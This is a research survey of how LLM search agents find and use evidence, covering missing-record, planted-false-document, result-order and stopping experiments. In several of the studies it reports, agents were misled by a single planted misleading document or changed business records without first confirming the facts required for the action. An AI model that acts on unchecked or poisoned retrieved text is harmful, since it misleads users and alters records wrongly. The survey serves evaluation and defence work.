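Some agents act on what they find, so a missing fact can do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that change records in simulated businesses. An agent asked to refund a duplicate charge, for example, should first establish that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. A program checks the tool calls to determine whether the agent obtained each required fact before acting.

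Lin and colleagues took 43 tasks that each call for a single action and made one decisive record unavailable in each. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its own harness. Withholding the record made the agents less likely to act, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but each agent still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 cases, or about half. In 65 of the 66 runs where the agents acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record. The researchers can't say whether the agents noticed that the record was missing before they acted.

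For 22 of the tasks, the researchers instead changed a field so that it ruled the action out. This reduced the rate of action by 55 to 70 points. The agents seem to respond more reliably to evidence against an action than to a lack of evidence for it.

The researchers then varied how the agents learned about the gap. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. When the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted less often, in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. This is surprising because the claim gave them an excuse to go ahead. It may have drawn their attention to a gap they would otherwise have overlooked, but the experiment doesn't test this.

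These agents were not doing web research, and 43 cases is a small sample. The result is still relevant to search agents because it distinguishes looking for a fact from requiring it. A search agent can likewise run a query about one clue, find nothing, and answer as if the clue had been confirmed.

### One false document

Search results can also contain a document that is wrong. *DRNOISE* has each agent attempt 100 tasks twice and plants such a document in the second run. One task asks which supplier both held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records to identify Brindle Components. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The second run adds only a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

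Among the four models that did well without the false document, between 73% and 98% of the tasks they had solved now ended with the false answer. The benchmark's researchers split the risk of this into two parts:

P(false answer) = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

Here r is the chance that the agent retrieves records that refute the false answer before it stops searching. δ₀ is the chance that it gives the false answer without having retrieved a refutation, and δ₁ is the chance that it does so despite having retrieved one. An agent with a low r needs to search further, while one with a high δ₁ needs to weigh its documents better.

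Tests with GPT-5.4 suggest that both problems occur. When the researchers put all the records and the false document directly in its prompt (r = 1), it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly and gave the false answer to 8. When it did its own searching, it answered 12 correctly. The false document seems to have made it stop early, since its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. The number of runs that returned a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16.

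Stopping early doesn't fully explain the errors, because at least 10 of those 16 runs still ended with the false answer. The agent had retrieved enough to work out the right answer, and the same model rarely made this mistake when given all the records in a clean prompt. Sixteen runs are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they are direct evidence that an oracle experiment can overestimate how well a model uses evidence during a search.

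Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in systems that write long reports. They tested two open-source research frameworks with three models each on 100 research tasks, and chose a false conclusion for each task. No report endorsed the false conclusion when the search results contained no planted document. When the researchers added one misleading document to the results, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed the conclusion. Adding more misleading documents made little difference. Reports that only mentioned the conclusion, or rejected it, did not count as endorsing it.

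Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models, including these three, judged misleading when asked to check them with a search tool. All three models could therefore recognise the documents as false, but they often didn't do so while writing a report. Checking one document is a narrower task, with no report to finish and a direct instruction to look for problems.

### Too little trust and too much

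Nemotron relies too little on the evidence when it repeats its own wrong answer despite a passage that contains the right one, while GPT-5.4 relies too much on one piece of evidence when it follows a false summary over the records that refute it. A general change in how much a model relies on retrieved text would reduce one of these faults and increase the other.

Suppose a retrieved document contradicts a model's belief in 100 cases, and the document is right in 80 of them and the model in the other 20. A model that always keeps its belief makes 80 mistakes. A model trained to always follow the document makes only 20, but in all 20 it believes a false document. Training it to be more sceptical in general would bring back some of the original mistakes. To avoid both kinds of mistake, the model has to tell reliable documents from unreliable ones, by searching for independent confirmation or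 comparing a claim with the records behind it.

On *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score with the false document from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67 and 64. The people who wrote those two instructions knew what kind of document was false. The higher scores therefore show that the model can do the checking, but a developer usually won't have that knowledge in advance.

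Checking can also reduce the number of correct answers. In one test by Pagadala and colleagues, half of Nemotron's 72 prompts contained decisive excerpts and half contained passages without the answer. When instructed to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and verify it first, Nemotron gave 13 correct answers instead of 24. Its abstentions rose from 3 to 14, and its unreadable answers from 1 to 12. More caution would also do little for gpt-oss when a user insists, since it already lost more answers by declining than by agreeing.

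Checking a report after it is written makes false conclusions less common but does not eliminate them. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent verify each finished report claim by claim, using the same search results as the first. Without defences, 60% to 76% of reports from one framework adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model; with the check, 20% to 58% did. Combining the check with an instruction to verify sources during the research gave the best results for two of the models, but for the third it did worse than either measure alone. The researchers suggest that the checking agent may have found the misleading document again and accepted it as accurate.

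Counts of utilization gaps can't show which remedy an agent needs, because they include both cases where the agent relied on its own memory instead of the retrieved evidence and cases where it relied on a false document.

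## Experiments that intervene in a running search

A search engine can list the right page without the agent seeing the relevant sentence, either because the agent doesn't open the page or because the harness shows it a different part of the text. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, both cases are utilization gaps. To tell such cases apart, researchers let an agent search as usual but change one thing along the way, such as the number of results, the top result or the point at which the agent must stop.

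The agent reacts to the change. If each search returns more results, the agent may write different queries or finish sooner, and any difference in accuracy includes the effects of those reactions. These experiments therefore measure the change's effect on the whole run.

### More results per search

The previous section described tests by Pagadala and colleagues in which the conversation contained a wrong answer. They also ran search agents with five and with 20 results per search, with a wrong guess in the conversation in both conditions. They tested Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Nano on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions each. The agents saw a title and a 500-character preview for each result and could open a page to read up to 6,000 characters of it. After 20 rounds of tool use, the harness prompted them for a final answer.

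With 20 results, the agents saw about 49 more distinct pages per question, and recall of gold documents rose by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). The share of runs in which the agent opened a gold page also changed little (−1.0 points, interval −7.0 to 5.0).

The interval is consistent with a modest gain, but better retrievers have achieved more. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with a neural retriever, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points for each point of recall gained. At that rate, 8.6 points of recall would add at least six points of accuracy, the top of the interval here. The two studies used different agents and slightly different measures of recall, so the comparison is rough. One likely reason for the difference is that a better retriever moves the right page up the list, while a longer list adds it between sixth and twentieth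 place, where the agent may ignore it.

Other studies have found that longer result lists can help or hurt. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), accuracy on seven question-answering datasets rose up to three results per query and fell from four onwards, much as it had for Search-R1. In *Search More, Think Less* (2026), agents trained for long searches kept scoring higher on BrowseComp as the number of results increased, though the gains were slower between 8 and 20. Differences between the questions probably explain much of this contrast. Those in the seven datasets mostly require one or two facts from Wikipedia, which the first few results tend to contain, while a BrowseComp question gives the agent many more chances to miss a page it needs.

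Longer result lists are also a poor substitute for new queries. Without a wrong guess in the conversation, the Qwen3.5 agent found 50.4% of the gold documents over about 15 searches. When Pagadala and colleagues took the same number of pages from a single search with the original question, they found 37.1%.

### Whether the agent opens the page

In a second experiment, Pagadala and colleagues put a gold page at the top of the agent's first search results, with its usual title and preview. The agent still had to decide whether to open it. The table shows how often the gold page appeared anywhere in the results and how often the agent opened a source with the decisive passage. Each cell gives the figure for runs without a wrong guess in the conversation, followed by the figure for runs with one.

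| Agent | Condition | Gold page listed | Decisive source opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | own search | 44%, 44% | 24%, 32% |
| Qwen3.5 | gold page on top | 100%, 100% | 40%, 36% |
| Nemotron | own search | 42%, 31% | 19%, 8% |
| Nemotron | gold page on top | 100%, 100% | 38%, 46% |

Even when the right page was ranked first, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Accuracy rose by 22.0 points for Qwen3.5 (interval 6 to 38) and by 10.0 points for Nemotron (interval −4 to 25). Qwen3.5's accuracy rose more than how often it opened a decisive source, so the preview alone may sometimes have helped it toward the right answer.

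These numbers come from only 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, with one run per question and condition, and both models ran with reasoning mode switched off. Putting the gold page in the first list, when an agent knows least about what it is looking for, may also make the agents look more careless than they are. In the bread example, the abstract would top the results of a search about fermented foods, with nothing in the preview about an author in West Bengal. An agent might reasonably pass over it then and open it ten searches later.

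The order of results matters for stronger models too. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models on sets of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events, so that memory was of little use. The first page of results always held the same three documents: one that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer, and one that was neutral. Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the two that supported an answer. Putting the misleading document first raised the share of runs that gave the wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5, 26.0 for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0 for MiniMax M2.5. For Claude Fable 5, also among the ten, too many responses were missing to establish even the direction of the effect.

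When the same models received all the evidence in the prompt, its order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. The position effect that has nearly disappeared from fixed prompts can therefore come back when a model has to choose what to read. But the two conditions also differed in how much evidence the models could see. The prompt contained five full documents, while the agents saw nine-word snippets and had three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

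The models also went wrong at different points. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but did so in 43% of the others. MiniMax M2.5 opened the supporting document in 181 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of those 181. A prompt that encourages an agent to open more pages might help Opus 5, but would do little for MiniMax. Xiao and Yu counted any incorrect reply containing the wrong name as giving the wrong answer, so a few of these replies may only have mentioned it.

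### Passages that never reach the agent

In some harnesses, the agent does not decide whether to open a page. Instead, a fixed program picks a passage from each page and returns only that. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmatic Search Agents*, call it an evidence-delivery gap when the search retrieves a page containing the supporting passage but the program does not return that passage.

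They measured this gap in 128 BrowseComp-Plus runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each search retrieved up to 20 documents, and a reranking model kept up to 10. A small language model then chose one passage from each remaining document. Other language models labelled the passages that supported the answer or one of the clues, and found 370 across 92 of the runs. The agent received 41.4% of these passages the first time they were available and 15.9% after a later search. It never received the other 42.7%.

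That last figure probably overstates how much information the agent missed. The program returns only one passage per document, so each search omits at least one supporting passage from any page that has two. Qian and colleagues also counted passages rather than facts, and a missing passage may repeat a fact that the agent already has from another page.

To find out whether the omissions did any harm, the researchers replayed runs up to the first search that left out a supporting passage, then continued each run in two ways. In one, the agent received the original results. In the other, they replaced one passage with the omitted passage from the same page. The query, the pages and the number of results stayed the same, so this isolates the effect of passage choice much better than a test that gives the agent whole documents.

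In 30 of the 55 pairs, the original results contained no supporting passage. Supplying one raised the number of correct answers from 19 to 24, or by 16.7 percentage points (interval 3.3 to 33.3). The average number of later search steps fell from 10.7 to 3.9. In the other 25 pairs, the agent had already received some support, and it answered 22 questions correctly either way.

The evidence that the passage reduced searches is stronger than the evidence that it improved accuracy. Qian and colleagues combined two groups of questions after seeing the results of both, and all five additional correct answers came from the first group. In the second group, the agent answered 8 of 11 questions correctly with or without the passage, but it needed about half as many further searches when it had the passage. An agent that misses a passage can often find the evidence again, but it has to search for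 longer and fills more of its context.

### Taking out one document

An agent may also need a passage that doesn't contain the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful passage says only that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor. A reader with only that passage couldn't answer the question, but the agent needs Lingle's name for its next query.

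To see how common such passages are, they had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer HotpotQA questions with up to four searches. For each of 23,322 documents that the agent had read, they removed the document, reran the search from that point, and compared the final answer, the quality of the next query's results and the number of turns. The typical removal changed none of these. But for 35.7% of the documents, removal made the run worse on balance even though the document on its own didn't help a reader answer the question.

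The true share of such "bridge" documents may be much smaller than 35.7%. Trivial changes to a prompt can also change what an agent does in a run, sometimes for the worse. Removing a document slightly improved the final answer on average, which suggests that many of the individual losses were noise of this kind. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that 35.7% is also almost exactly the share we would expect if a document's usefulness to a reader and its effect on the run were unrelated.

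Their count of names supports the idea more directly. Names typical of the relevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. Some of the names typical of relevant documents may already have been in the question, in which case they would have appeared in the queries anyway. Recall of gold documents doesn't count passages like the one about Lingle.

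### An answer in the context and none in the reply

Pagadala and colleagues also put a passage directly into the agent's instructions at the start of the run, then let the agent search freely. The passage was either decisive or neutral (on topic but without the answer). The decisive passage raised accuracy over the neutral one by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 (interval 35 to 66) and 22.4 points for Nemotron (8 to 40), on the same 25 and 26 questions as before.

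Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs (88%) with the decisive passage, close to the 89% it reached with the same passages and no search tools. It still made about eight searches per run, half as many as in the other conditions. Nemotron also reached 89% without search tools, but answered correctly in only 21 of 51 runs (41%) when it could search.

Nemotron had usually not misread the passage. In 19 of the 51 runs, it kept searching until the limit of 20 rounds and then returned an empty reply, even though the final request offered no tools. It gave an answer that the scoring program could read in 26 runs, and 21 of those were correct. Its accuracy of 41% is thus the product of two rates:

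26/51 × 21/26 = 0.51 × 0.81 = 0.41

An oracle experiment would have found only the 0.81, or something close to it, because a model without search tools can't go on searching.

Part of the first rate is an artefact of scoring, because the program rejected answers in bold type. Accepting them would have added four correct runs. The empty replies may also be specific to Nemotron in this configuration, with reasoning off. When Qwen3.5 had the decisive passage, it reached the round limit without answering only once. But an accuracy score counts an empty reply the same as a false answer, so other evaluations may contain failures like Nemotron's without showing them.

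### Persisting with a dead end

The experiments with fixed prompts could not show what happens when an agent has spent many steps on a wrong idea. Xiao and Yu tested this by starting agents with a record of ten steps along a dead end, presented as the agents' own. Comparison runs began with a neutral record of the same shape and length. Xiao and Yu then checked whether the agent switched to a productive line of search within 12 tool calls.

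After the neutral record, almost all the models switched every time. After the dead end, the switching rate fell by 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, 17.4 for GLM-5 and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5, and by 8 points or less for the other six models. Since both records were equally long, the content of the failed search must have caused the drop. Describing the earlier work in the prompt as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. Most current models evidently recover from ten wasted steps in a tiny collection, but a real search can involve many more wasted steps.

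A wrong suggestion from the user mostly caused retrieval gaps in GPT-5.6 Luna and utilization gaps in Claude Haiku 4.5. Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points, and the share of its runs that turned up any evidence against the suggestion fell by 55.5 points. Haiku's accuracy fell by 15.2 points, although its runs turned up such evidence as often as without the suggestion.

### Calling results useless and searching on

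An agent also has to recognise when a source is no longer useful. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a search tool that could be broken on purpose. Each HotpotQA question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the supporting facts. The agent could take eight actions, including the answer. When broken, the tool returned a paragraph from another question's collection. It was broken throughout some runs. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, broke from the third result on, or worked normally. No fixed rule, such as abandoning the tool after its first bad result, could do well in all of these conditions.

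After every result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether that result had been useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange. All the models whose judgments they recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most also called a supporting paragraph useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first saw it, but Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

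The agents rarely acted on these judgments. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant and recalled at the sixth step that the Barlow in the question was in a band, but it kept searching until it ran out of actions. The table shows how often agents whose tool was broken throughout answered after judging five results in a row useless. The last two columns give average success across all six failure patterns, first without and then with a rule described below.

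| Agent | Answered after five useless results | Success alone | Success with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Search-R1 | 29 of 165 | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not recorded | 63.2% | 65.3% |

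Counting how often agents stop doesn't reveal why they stop. If the tool is broken from the start, the number of useless results grows with every step, so an agent that simply answers at the sixth step seems to be responding to bad results. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answers | all results so far judged useless) − P(answers | latest judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

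Suppose an agent has just read its fourth result. In 100 runs it judged all four useless, and in another 100 it judged only the second useful. If it now answers in 30 runs of the first group and 10 of the second, Δ is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20, and the longer streak of useless results has made it more likely to stop. An agent that always answers after four results does so in both groups, so its Δ is zero.

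For the four general open models without help, Δ ranged from −0.02 to −0.11. A slightly negative value can be sensible, because an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also estimated the two influences separately. For the three smaller models, each additional useless result lowered the chance of stopping to answer by 0.01 to 0.02.

### Instructions and an enforced stop

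The initial instructions didn't tell the agents that they were limited to eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the agents had little reason to stop. When the instructions included both facts, the small models answered, but mostly with their last action. When the limit rose to 16, they waited until the sixteenth action to answer. An instruction to stop after five useless results in a row had some effect on Llama-3.1-8B (Δ = +0.09) and Qwen3-32B (Δ = +0.08), but not on the other two models.

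Zhang and colleagues then had the harness enforce that rule. After the model had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed the search tools and asked for an answer. Every agent's average success rose, though for Claude Sonnet 5 the gain could be due to chance. When the tool was broken throughout, Claude Haiku 4.5's share of correct answers rose from zero to 38%, so it could evidently have answered many of the questions without the tool.

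The models' own judgments account for only part of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues also tested the rule on the three smaller models with a random signal in place of the model's judgment, set to return "useless" about as often as the model did. For two of the models, the random signal produced more than half of the gain. Counting the words a result shared with the question worked about as well as the model's judgment. Much of the improvement seems to come from making the agent answer at all. For Qwen2.5-7B, stating the limit on actions was enough to raise success to 32.8%, compared with 23.7% with the rule.

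Search-R1 did not learn in training to respond to a failing source. When the tool was broken throughout, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until the end on 45%. Among runs at the same step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer series of failures than after a shorter one. Its judgments of the search results are also of little value here, because it called 89% of them useless even when the tool worked.

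Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that, without being told to, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. Most of its judgments were not saved, so Zhang and colleagues compared runs by when the tool had failed. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had been broken from the start than when it had broken at the third result. Yet on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have stopped it, Sonnet 5 kept going until it had used all its actions. These figures come from 100 questions.

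None of the main runs used a reasoning mode. When Qwen3-32B could reason at length before each action, it answered from memory on 97% of the questions with a fully broken tool, up from 11% without reasoning. But it also answered too early when more searching would have helped. Where the tool recovered after two failures, it answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions. Whether it stopped still didn't depend on how many useless results it had seen.

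The small collections limit how far these results apply to web search. With ten paragraphs, five useless results are strong evidence that the tool has failed. On BrowseComp-Plus, an agent may need more than 20 searches to find a handful of relevant documents, so long runs of useless results are normal. A rule that stopped the agent after five useless results would end many searches that were going well. Even in the small collections, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% when the tool recovered after five failures.

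Stopping early also helps only if the model can already answer the question. When the tool never works, every correct answer comes from memory or a lucky guess. Models know many of the Wikipedia facts in HotpotQA but far fewer of the answers in BrowseComp-Plus. On BrowseComp-Plus, an agent that notices its search is failing would usually do better to try another approach or report that it has found nothing.

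### What the second factor contains

Lu and colleagues' factor P(used | retrieved) thus covers several steps. Once a search has listed the right page, the agent has to open it, receive the relevant passage, judge it correctly, stop searching and give an answer. A gain at one step can disappear at the next, as it did when agents got longer lists of results but opened no more of the right pages.

Failures at different steps also need different fixes. A better preview could help an agent that doesn't open the right page, but an agent that has the passage and never replies needs a harness that makes it finish. Both failures count as utilization gaps, and an oracle experiment would detect neither.

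## What records of complete searches show

The experiments so far show that an agent can fail at any step between finding a page and giving an answer, but not how often each failure happens when nobody interferes. To count failures, researchers let agents search normally, save the trajectories and compare them with the document labels. They can cover thousands of runs this way, but they have to infer causes from correlations.

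### Six agents, one search engine

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues published a detailed count of this kind. They ran six open-weight agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same harness and retriever, for a total of 4,980 runs. The harness rejected about one in nine of Tongyi DeepResearch's queries for being in the wrong format, which put that agent at a disadvantage.

| Agent | Correct | Gold documents found | No answer | Searches (median) | Final context in tokens (median) |
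|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% | 33 | 86,000 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 30 | 84,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 19 | 66,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 0.7% | 21 | 72,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% | 22 | 68,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 9.8% | 14 | 52,000 |

Agents that found more of the evidence were more accurate. Across the six agents, accuracy correlated at 0.99 with recall of evidence documents and at only 0.16 with the size of the final context, though six agents are too few to put much weight on either number. The most accurate agent searched least and the least accurate searched most, but this doesn't mean that agents should search less. Agents search until they think they have the answer, so a long search is often a result of failing to find it. Liu and colleagues interpret this pattern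 the same way.

They then sorted every failed run by whether any search had returned a gold document, counting it as a utilization gap if one had and a retrieval gap if none had. Retrieval gaps made up between 51.6% and 64.1% of failures for five of the agents, but 52.0% of Kimi K2.6's failures were utilization gaps. Kimi's accuracy was within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, and Liu and colleagues use this pair to argue that agents with the same score can need opposite fixes. But the other 48.0% of Kimi's failures were retrieval gaps, so it has almost as much to fix in its searching as in its use of documents.

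### The same question with and without a gold document

Question difficulty alone could make recall and accuracy rise and fall together, so Liu and colleagues looked at the 366 questions where some agents had found a gold document and others had not. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

This is strong evidence that agents rarely succeed without finding a gold document, but weaker evidence that the document caused their success, because an agent that already has the answer can easily find the document. Suppose an agent guesses from the clues that the publication is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making* and searches for that title. If the search returns the abstract, the run is counted as finding a gold document and answering correctly, although the document only confirmed the guess. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison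 can't separate skill at writing queries from knowledge that helps an agent write them.

The comparison also tends to be between strong agents and weak ones, because strong agents find gold documents more often. In a regression that compared agents only on the same question, differences in recall accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's lead over gpt-oss-120b. Better use of the documents is an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

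### Early evidence and long tails

Liu and colleagues split each run into episodes, each consisting of one search and any pages the agent opened before the next search. Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence document. In 20% to 29% of episodes, the agent got only evidence it already had, and in 50% to 70% it got none. The median run had two or three episodes that added new evidence.

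The agents found most of their evidence early. After five episodes, GLM 5.1 had found a gold document in 51.9% of its runs and Tongyi DeepResearch in 28.8%. After 25 episodes, every agent was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final share. Failed runs lasted 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but on average they found their last new evidence document at most about seven episodes later.

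Liu and colleagues estimate that agents limited to 20 episodes would keep 86% to 92% of their correct answers. The estimate assumes that an agent stopped early would give the same answer it gave later, which only a stopping experiment like those in the previous section can test.

The tail also has different explanations in different runs. Once an agent had found its first gold document, 58% to 74% of later episodes added no evidence. A better stopping rule might have prevented many of these episodes, though some may have been useful checks. An agent without a gold document has good reason to continue, but it needs better queries. The agents mostly tried new wording or new angles that also failed to reach the evidence. They rarely repeated themselves. gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate, nearly duplicating its previous query 5.0% of the time, and the others did so at most 1.5% of the time.

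Search snippets took up 66% to 85% of the context, and opened pages only 2% to 16%. The median agent opened one to three pages per question, so "found a gold document" often means only that its snippet appeared in the search results, as in the tests by Pagadala and colleagues.

### Runs that end without an answer

The counts so far include runs that ended without an answer. Without those runs, the share of retrieval gaps falls from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi. The published percentages imply the following breakdown of all questions.

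| Outcome | Kimi K2.6 | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 69.2% | 52.2% |
| Wrong answer, gold document found | 10.8% | 6.0% |
| Wrong answer, no gold document found | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| No answer, gold document found | 5.2% | 14.6% |
| No answer, no gold document found | 11.3% | 23.4% |

Removing unanswered runs lowered the share of retrieval gaps because most of those runs had not found a gold document, about 62% of them for Tongyi and 68% for Kimi. Liu and colleagues explain the shift for Tongyi by noting that runs which overflowed the context had often already retrieved a gold document, but removing such runs would have raised the share. These agents tended to keep searching until they filled the context when they lacked the evidence, and they had usually seen a gold document when they gave a wrong answer.

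The answered runs are therefore the relevant ones for judging how far to trust an agent's answers, and in them utilization gaps account for 61% of Tongyi's errors and 76% of Kimi's. They are a biased sample for finding out what limits the agent, because the hardest questions are missing. The other five agents scored only between 10.5% and 59.0% on the questions where Tongyi overflowed. The balance between retrieval and utilization gaps among answered runs also depends on the harness. If the harness forced every agent to answer, many of the unanswered runs would become wrong answers without a gold document, and the share of retrieval gaps would rise again.

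### What Kimi would gain from better use or better retrieval

Kimi failed on 30.8% of the questions. Its failures divide into

30.8 × 0.520 = 16.0 points of utilization gaps

30.8 × 0.480 = 14.8 points of retrieval gaps

If we assume that Kimi found a gold document in every run it got right, it found one on 69.2 + 16.0 = 85.2% of questions and answered 69.2 / 85.2 = 81% of those correctly. If it answered correctly whenever it found a gold document, its accuracy would rise by 16 points, to about 85%. If it instead found a gold document for every question and still answered 81% of them correctly, its accuracy would rise by 14.8 × 0.81 = 12 points, to about 81%.

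The assumption is nearly right. If Kimi was correct in 2.2% of the runs where it found no gold document, which is the rate on the 366 disputed questions, those correct answers would account for only a third of a percentage point. The estimated gain from retrieval is less certain, because the questions on which Kimi found no gold document are probably harder than average, and it might answer fewer than 81% of them even with the document.

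A found document raises accuracy only when the agent also uses it. Better use can therefore raise accuracy more than better retrieval, even for an agent whose failures are mostly retrieval gaps. Retrieval gaps make up 57% of Tongyi's failures, but by the same calculation perfect use would add about 21 points and perfect retrieval about 20. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, would still gain more from perfect retrieval (about 26 points) than from perfect use (about 22), because it found a gold document on only 59.6% of questions.

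### How much evidence agents use depends on the definition

*LiveBrowseComp* reports that agents make much worse use of evidence, although it relies on the same questions and embedding model. Whenever a search returned evidence supporting the answer, the study counted that evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate of use was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1.

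GLM 5.1 was also the strongest agent in the study by Liu and colleagues. It found a gold document on 86.0% of questions and answered 74.1% correctly, so it correctly answered about six in seven of the questions for which it found one. The difference in harnesses is unlikely to explain a drop from six in seven to one in four. Much of the drop comes from the researchers counting different things.

Suppose four searches in one run return the bread abstract. The model notes the title after the first, doesn't mention it after the other three, and gives the correct answer twenty steps later. *LiveBrowseComp* would record a use rate of one in four, while Liu and colleagues would record a success. Such repeats are common, since at least a fifth of episodes in their runs returned only evidence that the agent already had.

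The three-round limit also excludes evidence that an agent uses later. But if a model quotes the right document and draws the wrong conclusion from it, *LiveBrowseComp* counts the evidence as used, while Liu and colleagues would call the result a utilization gap. Neither definition is a stricter version of the other.

Memory complicates the definition further. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) proposes counting an agent as sufficiently informed if it has every necessary fact, whether from search or memory, and then checking whether it answers correctly or refuses appropriately. Under this approach, an agent that remembered the fact in the gold document instead of retrieving it, retrieved the rest and still answered wrongly would have failed at synthesis, whereas Liu and colleagues would call the same run a retrieval gap.

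They had to change their definition when they repeated the study on the open web, where documents are unlabelled. A language model instead judged whether the facts an agent had gathered were enough to answer the question. They gave four of the agents 200 BrowseComp questions and a commercial search service. As before, accuracy rose with the evidence gathered rather than with the number of tool calls. GLM 5.1 again did best, with 64.0% correct and about 65 calls per question, while DeepSeek V4 Pro made 81 calls and scored 61.5%. Tongyi scored 42.5% and Qwen3.5 30.5%.

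Retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of failures on the open web, a much larger share than on BrowseComp-Plus. The web may be harder to search, but the new definition also counts some utilization gaps as retrieval gaps, because a gold document alone may not be sufficient evidence.

### Where the queries come from

*LiveBrowseComp* also traced the key information in each query to the place where it first appeared. In every model studied, that place was the model's own reasoning for more than half of the queries, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. The paper interprets this as a sign that agents mostly search to confirm what they already believe.

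But many hard questions require guessing. In the bread example, an agent has to think of bread before any document can suggest it. A query based on a guess is a mistake only if the agent ignored a better lead, and knowing where the query came from isn't enough to tell whether the agent did.

A study of real search traffic seems to give a more favourable result. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analyzed 14.44 million requests that outside agents had sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for researchers. For each query after the first, they took the words that were not in the previous query and calculated

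(new words that appear in earlier search results) / (all new words)

The average was 54%. Near-duplicate queries, which made up about a third of the transitions, lowered it because the measure is zero when a query contains no new words. Without them, the average would have been about 70%.

These results are compatible. If a query combines one guessed name with three words from an earlier page, Ning and colleagues' measure traces 75% of it to retrieved text, but *LiveBrowseComp* would attribute the query to the model if the guessed name was the key information. Words can also match by coincidence, especially when the earlier results are long and on the same topic. Ning and colleagues stress that a match doesn't show that the retrieved text caused the query. They also could not see what the agents had read or whether the agents' answers were right.

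### Papers found and then dropped

In a literature search, using a document means recognising that it belongs on the list. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, with 207 of their own projects. Search agents then received questions describing each project at an early stage and had to find those papers in a collection of about 191,000.

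In one run, the first search by an agent built on OpenAI's o3 returned two of the four target papers, ranked first and fifth. Its next search returned one of them again. The agent made about twenty more calls, then left both papers out of its final list. Over all the questions, this agent listed 36% of the target papers in its top 20. Its searches had returned about half of all the target papers, so it left out roughly a quarter of those it found.

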